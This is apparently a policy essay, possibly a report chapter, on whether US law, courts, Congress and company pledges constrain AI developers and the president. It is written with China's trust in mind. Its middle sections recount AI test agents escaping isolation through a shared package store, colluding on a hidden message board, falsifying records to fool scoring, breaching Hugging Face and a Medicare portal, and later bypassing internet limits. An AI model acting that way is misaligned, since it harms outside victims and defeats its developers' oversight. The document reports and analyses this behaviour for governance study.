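The best evidence for American reliability comes from alliances, so it does not justify much confidence that the United States would keep a promise of restraint to China. A promise backed only by a president's word would probably hold while keeping it required little sacrifice or while China could punish a breach. A promise written into statute might hold for longer, and China would have a good chance of learning if someone broke it. There is no good precedent for a country keeping such a promise to its main rival after gaining the power to ignore it.

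## Whether American institutions have bound the AI companies

The safety promise has had a more direct test than the restraint promise. In 2026, AI agents built by American companies escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers, which gives some evidence of what happens in the United States when a frontier developer loses control of its systems. By then, several states had passed laws on frontier developers, and the companies had made their own promises.

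### What the states require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that these are single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, through loss of control, crimes that an AI commits on its own, or help with weapons of mass destruction. Developers must also send the state their assessments of the risks from models they use internally, which China's model registration doesn't cover.

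A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or less if someone is in imminent danger, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Another law firm, O'Melveny, notes that the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Outsiders will learn little from these reports. CalMatters (2025) explained that the public can't obtain them through records requests, and that even the copies for legislators and the governor may leave out what companies call trade secrets. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce its own report on incidents.

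The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A loss of control normally counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that breaks into another company and steals data may not meet either test.

Each company writes its own plan. The attorney general can penalise a company for departing from its published plan, but the company may weaken the plan at any time if it publishes the new version and gives a reason.

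KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, was the first American law to require outside safety auditors. An auditor can look for problems that a company has missed or would rather not report. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025, but the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

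States can also use older laws against AI companies. By November 2026, at least eight had sued OpenAI over harm its chatbot allegedly did to children and other users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### Attempts to override the states

Congress can replace state laws with a federal one, and much of the industry wants it to, because companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. The Trump administration agrees. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes most of the attempts so far:

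- In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He also barred states with "onerous" laws from receiving some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
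- In June 2026, two members of the House of Representatives published a draft with a three-year freeze on state laws (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).
- In July 2026, the same two members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

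The FRONTIER Act would have taken over most of what California and Illinois now regulate. In November, Trahan proposed a change that would let stricter state laws survive. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. She may proceed without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

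Veto points have favoured the states, because California and New York acted first and their opponents have so far lacked the votes to undo what they did.

The White House had more success against a state bill that had not yet passed. A Republican legislator in Utah had proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026, the White House told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable". The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Its sponsor then beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

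### Promises without a law behind them

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor and involve their boards, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

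These steps are sensible but voluntary. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He also created a federal task force on AI, but El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found no role for it in enforcing the agreement.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents from companies and sue them. An official confirmed that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). However, the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the new task force that is supposed to keep the United States ahead in AI, so he may be reluctant to slow down the companies responsible for that lead.

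The companies can change their own safety policies even more easily. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A real argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But this was already true when Anthropic made the pledge, and a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic's pledge rested only on reputation, like the Stuart kings' promises to repay their loans. SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent Anthropic from changing its policy.

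The table compares these constraints as they stood in early December 2026.

| Constraint | Legally binding? | Does an outsider check it? | How easily reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Partly: the state receives confidential reports | With difficulty: the legislature or Congress would have to act |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Yes: outside auditors | With difficulty, as in California |
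| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Partly: the state receives reports | With difficulty, as in California |
| State consumer and nuisance laws | Yes | Yes: attorneys general and judges | With difficulty: they apply to all businesses |
| FTC inquiry | The FTC can demand documents, but the inquiry creates no new rules | Yes: federal investigators | Easily: the commission can close it |
| White House Accord | No | In principle: auditors whom the companies hire | Easily: a company can ignore it |
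| Company safety policies | Partly: California can enforce the current version | Only if the company invites someone | Easily: the company can rewrite them |

The state laws come out best, but they mostly require companies to write things down and report them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents that attacked it in July 2026 were taking an OpenAI test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret code. OpenAI wanted to see what its models could do, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have and relied on isolating them from the internet and from one another. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

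OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the isolation failed. The agents could all reach Artifactory, a store of software packages with its own internet connection. They found ways to leave one another messages there and send internet requests through it.

Many of the agents had been given tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents had already worked out how to get the secret codes by cheating, but believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version didn't check how the codes were obtained, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

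Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Some recognised that it was wrong and refused, but most of those active on the message board at the time took part.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and notices forbidden internet access |
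| 4–5 July | Agents overload Artifactory; OpenAI's security team starts repairs but doesn't recognise the wider problem |
| 8 July | Agents rebuild their message board |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a security alert and connects its agents to the attack |
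| 21 July | OpenAI admits its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports |

Hugging Face, the victim, found the attack first. It contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement five days before OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Accounts conflict over which company told the other. OpenAI says its own alert led it to the connection and that it then told Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned of the problem only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

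OpenAI could have known sooner on either account. It already had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the attack. Two came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. They could interview staff and had access to about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board.

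The researchers had considerable access to material that a company would normally keep secret, and their findings embarrassed OpenAI. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent.

But OpenAI chose the dates the researchers would investigate, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well the company had handled the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained. The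 researchers say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

The evidence was also hard to check. At least 96 of the records contained actions that agents had falsified while testing ways to fool the scoring system. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Agents running on the same model had joined the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that the model had misled them.

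Their report is therefore good evidence about the agents but offers little evidence of whether OpenAI was negligent. An American air crash investigator does not need an airline's permission to examine whether the airline was negligent. According to The Decoder, METR has called for broader investigations into the causes of such incidents and thinks these investigations could take weeks or months.

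### What the companies paused

OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the research model. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for its newest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools during training or testing. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to stop the work if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

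These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

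Anthropic had similar problems. It said in July that its models had escaped from tests and broken into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In August it said it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

The pauses are better evidence of concern than a statement would be, because OpenAI gave up training time and delayed a product while competing with several other companies. But the companies decided when each pause would start and end.

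### The Medicare portal

The Australian government didn't notice when an OpenAI agent breached one of its health portals on 18 June 2026. The agent was looking for answers during a test and obtained unpublished statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, by writing to a publicly listed email address (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)).

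Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry and said the company's response was "not good enough". OpenAI says its agent did not obtain personal health records.

Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. No American law appears to have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The breach caused no injuries, and SB 53 requires companies to report to California, not to foreign victims. Australia is now considering its own reporting law.

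### The case that American oversight worked

People who trust American oversight can point out how quickly these failures became public. Within seven weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, anyone could read how the agents had organised it and which warnings OpenAI had missed. Hugging Face had its own reasons to publish, and its announcement made it harder for OpenAI to stay silent. By contrast, the extent of SARS in Beijing became public only after a whistleblower exposed it.

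California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI a subpoena in September and sued the company on 16 November. He accuses it of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes to its practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

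California had a financial reason to leave OpenAI alone. The state attracted $366 billion in technology venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Chinese provincial officials face a similar temptation to protect local AI companies, but Bonta answers to voters, so he has a reason to act even when it might cost the state money.

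OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier California AI bill in 2024, asked the state to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing. The political effects also reached Congress, where more than two dozen House members formed a caucus on AI safety. In an exit poll after November's congressional elections, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), though some of them were probably concerned about electricity bills rather than rogue AI agents.

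### The case that it did not

Sceptics can reply that nearly everything the public knows came from a company or a victim. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, and OpenAI identified the attacker. OpenAI also told Australia about the Medicare breach and admitted to California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. If that is true, even one of the country's most powerful state law officers doesn't know how often OpenAI's agents have escaped.

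The penalties may also be too small to deter anyone. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant under older laws, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). He is not suing under SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named OpenAI organisations would owe $400,000 between them. It could count many more, such as one for each customer it found OpenAI had misled. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably hurt the company more than the fines, but no court has yet ruled on the case.

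The most serious objection is that no regulator could have stopped the tests in July. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to get approval before running them, and no official had clear authority to halt them when the first agents reached the internet in May. A judge could have ordered OpenAI to stop, but only if someone outside the company had known enough to sue. China's ruling party could have shut down such tests at once, but it too would have had to find out about them first.

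The legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws seem to share some of this worry. In September they asked the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They did not intend the pact to replace legislation.

The defenders are right that American institutions help expose accidents. These institutions have made it hard for a company to hide an accident once an outsider knows about it, and they can make the company pay for it afterwards. Other countries therefore have better information about American AI than they would otherwise. But the sceptics are right that the institutions do not reliably prevent accidents. Keeping frontier systems under control still depends mainly on their developers, so other countries do not yet have much reason to expect it.

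### What the next Congress could change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. They have promised hearings on AI companies' safety incidents, and committees can subpoena companies that refuse to cooperate. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to require incident reports and let the government block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. Those measures would fill part of the gap, but a power to halt internal tests would have been more useful against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were running on a model OpenAI never intended to release.

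Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, and Congress can override a president's veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Democrats have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. That is possible on an issue that worries voters in both parties, but until it happens, most AI regulation will have to come from the states.

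## Whether American institutions have bound the president

California can sue OpenAI, but it can't stop a president from using AI against another country, so the promise of restraint depends on federal limits. These come from the laws on war and covert operations, the courts and Congress. The hardest case for these limits is a first strike, which Patell and Guest define as a preemptive attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation. A first strike need not involve nuclear weapons. For example, an AI system might break into the networks China's leaders would use to order a nuclear launch, and disable those networks within minutes.

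### Force without a vote

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used what they call "limited" force on their own authority. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 to restrain this practice. A president who sends forces into hostilities without approval must report to Congress within 48 hours. He must end the fighting after 60 days unless Congress authorises it, although he can take another 30 days to withdraw.

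Presidents of both parties have argued that particular operations fell outside these rules. In 2011, the Obama administration said its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. In 2018, the Justice Department argued that strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. The Trump administration said it did not need Congress's approval for its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, which it justified partly as defending another country. Patell and Guest note that a president could likewise justify an AI attack on a rival as help for an American ally.

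The War Powers Resolution's time limits would be almost useless against an AI-enabled first strike. The 48-hour report could reach Congress after the attack was over, and the attack would not last long enough to reach the 60-day limit. Government lawyers would find it hard to describe an attempt to disarm a nuclear power as limited force, because a failed attempt could start a nuclear war. But the president's own lawyers would make that judgement, probably in secret, and American courts have usually declined to decide whether a president may use force.

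### The war with Iran

The 2026 war with Iran tested the same law over a much longer period. The United States and Israel began the war in late February without a vote in Congress, and their strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Six days later, the House of Representatives rejected a measure that would have required Congress's approval for further attacks, according to KIOS's *House rejects measure to constrain Trump's authorities in Iran* (2026).

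| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Trump formally notifies Congress, which starts the 60-day clock |
| 4–5 March | The Senate and the House (212–219) reject measures to limit the war |
| 7 April | The two sides agree a ceasefire |
| 1 May | The 60 days run out; Trump tells Congress that hostilities have "terminated" |
| 23 June | A resolution against the war clears both chambers; Trump ignores it |
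| 7 July | American strikes resume |
| Later in July | The House adopts another resolution (214–208); the Senate rejects a similar one (47–49) |
| 24 September | The Senate rejects a House resolution (49–50) |
| 19 November | The Senate rejects another House resolution (48–51) |

The administration avoided the 60-day limit by reinterpreting it. On 30 April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the clock stopped during a ceasefire, as CBS News' *Senate rejects Democrats' 6th Iran war powers resolution ahead of 60-day deadline* reported. The next day, Trump declared that hostilities had ended, although the United States was still blockading Iranian ports. In May, the Republican senator Lisa Murkowski told Hegseth that hostilities did not appear to have ended. He replied that the president had "all the authorities he needs", even to resume full military strikes, according to The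 Spokesman-Review's *Senate rejects bill to halt Iran war despite lawmakers' growing frustrations*.

The resolution that cleared Congress in June failed for a different reason. It was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. The 1973 law requires the president to withdraw forces if Congress passes such a resolution, but CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* explains that administrations of both parties have called this procedure unconstitutional. They have a serious argument, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't take legally binding action without giving the president a chance to veto it.

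Congress could send the president a measure to end a war, but he could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. He can therefore continue a war that most of Congress opposes if 34 of the 100 senators support him, even though the Constitution was supposed to require a majority of Congress to start one.

A president also has ways to keep the support of those 34 senators. The day after the Senate adopted the June resolution, Trump criticised the Republicans who had supported it at what CBS News called a "testy" lunch. Several key Republicans then changed their votes, and a separate measure against the war failed.

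### Secret operations and secret weapons

A president might not use the war powers rules for an AI attack. American law defines covert action as activity meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. A cyber attack that made Chinese radars appear to break down by themselves would fit this definition.

The president normally has to tell the intelligence committees of both chambers about a covert action within 48 hours of approving it and before it begins. Patell and Guest describe three exceptions:

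- In "extraordinary circumstances", he can tell only the "Gang of Eight", the group made up of both parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior members from both parties on the two intelligence committees.
- He can give no advance notice if he later informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains the delay. Presidents and Congress have disagreed about what "timely" means.
- After 180 days, he can keep the information from the full committees for longer by telling the Gang of Eight that the extraordinary circumstances continue.

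Patell and Guest warn that these exceptions could keep Congress uninformed indefinitely. A president would especially want to use them for a first strike, because a leak would ruin the operation. Half of the Gang of Eight normally belong to the opposition, so a president who told the group would have to face some critics. But the group's members couldn't veto the operation, and secrecy rules would prevent them from warning the public.

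The weapon itself could be secret too. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive technology through special access programmes, which limit information to people it has specifically approved. It normally reports on these programmes to Congress, but the secretary of defense can waive part of the reporting for a given programme. He then has to inform only the chair, the senior opposition member and a few staff of each defence and intelligence committee. That would be about a dozen of Congress's 535 members.

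An AI-designed weapon could therefore go from development to use while nearly all of Congress knew nothing about it. The president's opponents can't expose a broken promise if they don't know where to look, so Chinese officials could learn little from their silence. Patell and Guest propose tightening the rules on both covert action and special access programmes.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits

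A company can also limit what the government does with AI by refusing to sell it a model for certain uses. Anthropic tried this with the Defense Department. The company had a Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

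On 27 February 2026, Trump and Hegseth announced that federal agencies had to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and that defence contractors could not do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Anthropic's models were a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier for security reasons. The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

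On 8 April, a day after the ceasefire with Iran, the federal appeals court in Washington refused the company's request to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

Anthropic won in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation made under the first law. That law covers only the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith did not fit that description. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record that the government submitted to justify its actions "slim".

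The Washington court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. The second law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that Anthropic did this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but said the law was about "what Anthropic does, not why", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. They also rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety, although the California court had found unlawful retaliation.

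Trump had nominated both judges in the majority. The dissenter, Karen Henderson, a George H. W. Bush nominee, warned that the ruling would let the government exclude any contractor that enforces contract terms the government dislikes.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On 18 November, the administration opposed the request, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The full court may well agree to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, notes that it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in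 three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon's position has a reasonable defence. Unlike the president and Congress, Anthropic is not elected, so it is not obvious that a company should decide how the armed forces use AI. A government is also entitled to choose its suppliers. But a promise to keep AI use within the law restrains a president no more than the law itself does, and the laws on military force and secrecy give him wide discretion.

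The ruling also makes it less likely that AI systems will restrain a president by refusing orders, as soldiers sometimes have. The Pentagon can now exclude a supplier because its model refuses, so other companies have a commercial reason to sell models that don't. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would have done little to reassure China, because the company's two limits did not rule out using Claude to plan an attack on Chinese networks.

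### Fable 5 and the president's discretion

The government has also shown that it can stop a company from offering a model to the public. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to prohibit all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic then cut off its customers' access to both.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying technology, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had told the government about a way around these safeguards that gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos 5, which is very good at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' public models.

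The Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 in late June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look harder for security risks, work with officials on future releases and report malicious use of its models. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The White House also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI said this should not become normal.

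This is useful evidence for the safety promise. American officials got a company to withdraw its most advanced models in a day, the kind of power that people who trust Chinese control usually think the United States lacks. But officials acted only because Amazon had told them about the problem, and export law governs foreigners' access to technology, so it is a clumsy way to make AI tests safer.

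The episode is more worrying for the restraint promise. Officials decided who could use one of the world's most capable models, then changed their decision, without needing approval from Congress or a judge for either step. For several days in late June, only selected American organisations had access to Mythos 5. A rival that fears an American lead could see this as a small example of how the government might keep a much more powerful system to itself.

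Trump's other steps on AI also left the decisions to him. A 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government early access to new models, but a president can revoke such an order at any time. In September, Axios reported that Trump had rejected AI guardrails and said the only one needed was a strong and smart president. In October, he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead his new Super Intelligence Force, which answers to him. Relying on one person's judgement does not address the type shift problem.

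### A regulator the president cannot dismiss

Congress might try to solve this problem by creating an AI regulator that is independent of the president. For most of the past century, it made certain commissions independent by allowing presidents to dismiss their members only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935.

On 29 June 2026, the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise his power, because he answers to voters for what they do. Roberts wrote that Congress can set up independent agencies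 to help with its own work but may not "foist those agencies upon the President", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*.

Roberts' reasoning is about accountability to American voters, so it gives a foreign government little reassurance. If Congress created an AI agency that could write rules, fine companies and block dangerous models, it would look much like the FTC. The president could therefore almost certainly dismiss its leaders, including any who objected to the military's own use of AI.

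The Court did leave some room for independence. According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Roberts gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, as examples of bodies that do not necessarily exercise executive power. On the same day, the Court ruled against the administration's attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. That decision was narrow and rested on the administration's failure to let her argue her case, as Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. Congress could try to model an AI regulator on the Federal Reserve, but it would have to persuade the Court that policing AI companies is more like running a central bank than enforcing consumer law.

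A safer option would be an inspection office that belongs to Congress, like the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies and whose head the president can't dismiss. A similar office for AI could investigate and publish its findings, though it couldn't order anyone to stop. How much it would support the promise of restraint would depend on its access to classified programmes, which presidents would probably resist. The president can't dismiss state regulators either, but they have no authority over the armed forces.

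### What the midterm elections changed

NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) predicts many investigations of the administration once Democrats take over both chambers in January. They will also be able to block Trump's nominees, including judges, and he will need their agreement to fund the government. But he has promised to be "Mr. Veto" and block their legislation.

The election shows that voters can punish a president's party for a war. *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (Associated Press, 2026) reports a poll in which about seven in ten voters said Congress was not doing enough to check the president. Voters also named the war and its effect on the economy among their main concerns. Democratic senator Tim Kaine said they were angry that the president had started a war after promising not to.

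But voters seem to have cared mostly about how the war harmed Americans. Fuel prices had soared, and more than a dozen American service members had died by July. A successful AI attack on China might do Americans very little harm, at least at first, so voters would have less reason to object. Maine voters also voted out Susan Collins, one of the few Republican senators who had repeatedly voted to restrain Trump, so legislators could not conclude from the election that opposing a president's war would save their seats.

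The election did not immediately change Congress's behaviour either. When the Senate rejected the resolution against the war on 19 November, two Republicans who had supported earlier resolutions voted against it. One of them, Thom Tillis, said that the resolution was only a statement and that he had already made his.

Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran* that Kaine said Democrats were considering using their control of funding instead. This is probably Congress's strongest check, because a president can veto a law ordering him to stop fighting but can't veto a refusal to fund the war. A long war needs new money, and the one with Iran had already cost more than $29 billion by mid-May. An AI-enabled first strike might need no new money, because it would use systems the government had already built. Congress would have to refuse funding while those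 systems were still in development, when most members might not know they existed.

### How far to discount a president's promise

People who think American institutions still constrain presidents can cite several events from 2026. A company sued the Pentagon during a war and won one of its two cases. A Chinese company in a dispute with the army would have no independent court to turn to. The American company says it lost billions in business, but it continued to prosper, with a reported valuation of more than $900 billion. A Congress controlled by Trump's own party passed a resolution against his war, and voters then gave both chambers to the opposition. Chinese officials could follow all of this in the news.

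The other side can reply that these checks worked only after the president had acted, and that similar delays would give a president time to carry out a first strike. Judge Lin set aside the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic six months after Trump and Hegseth announced their action against the company. Congress took almost four months to pass a resolution on Iran, and the resolution had no legal effect. Voters had to wait more than eight months to vote.

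American institutions are therefore better at restraining slow uses of an AI lead than fast ones. If a president used AI to pressure China over several years, he would need money from Congress, his party would have to survive elections, and companies could challenge his orders in court. Chinese leaders could reasonably give some weight to those obstacles. They have much less reason to believe a promise not to launch a sudden attack, because the president could order one without approval from anyone outside the executive branch.

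## How American oversight could change the calculations of China's leaders

Even partial trust in American restraint could make China's leaders less afraid of coming second. If they were racing mainly out of fear, they might then slow down and take fewer risks with their own AI, but they would carry on if they wanted growth or prestige.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose China's leaders must choose between racing and holding back. Racing means speeding up work on advanced AI and accepting a greater risk of accidents in return. It makes an American lead less likely and may bring other gains, but it also uses up money and scarce computer chips. The leaders race if

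d × p × L + g > a × A + c

| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| p | The chance, in the leaders' view, that the United States would use an AI lead against their regime | 0.5 |
| L | What they would lose if it did | 100 |
| d | How far racing cuts the chance of an American lead | 0.3 |
| g | Other gains from racing, such as growth and prestige | 0 |
| a | The added chance of a disastrous accident | 0.06 |
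| A | What they would lose in such an accident | 100 |
| c | The direct cost of racing | 3 |

With these values, racing prevents an expected 15 units of harm to the leaders from the United States (0.3 × 0.5 × 100). Its downsides for them total 9 units (0.06 × 100 + 3), so they race. If stronger American oversight persuaded them to lower p to 0.2, racing would prevent only 6 units of harm, and they would hold back.

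The leaders change their minds when p falls below 0.3. A small fall from 0.35 to 0.25 would therefore matter, while a much larger one from 0.9 to 0.4 would not. Even a fall to 0.2 may not be enough if something else changes too:

| Case | Gain from racing | Cost of racing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak American oversight (p = 0.5) | 15 | 9 | Race |
| Credible oversight (p = 0.2) | 6 | 9 | Hold back |
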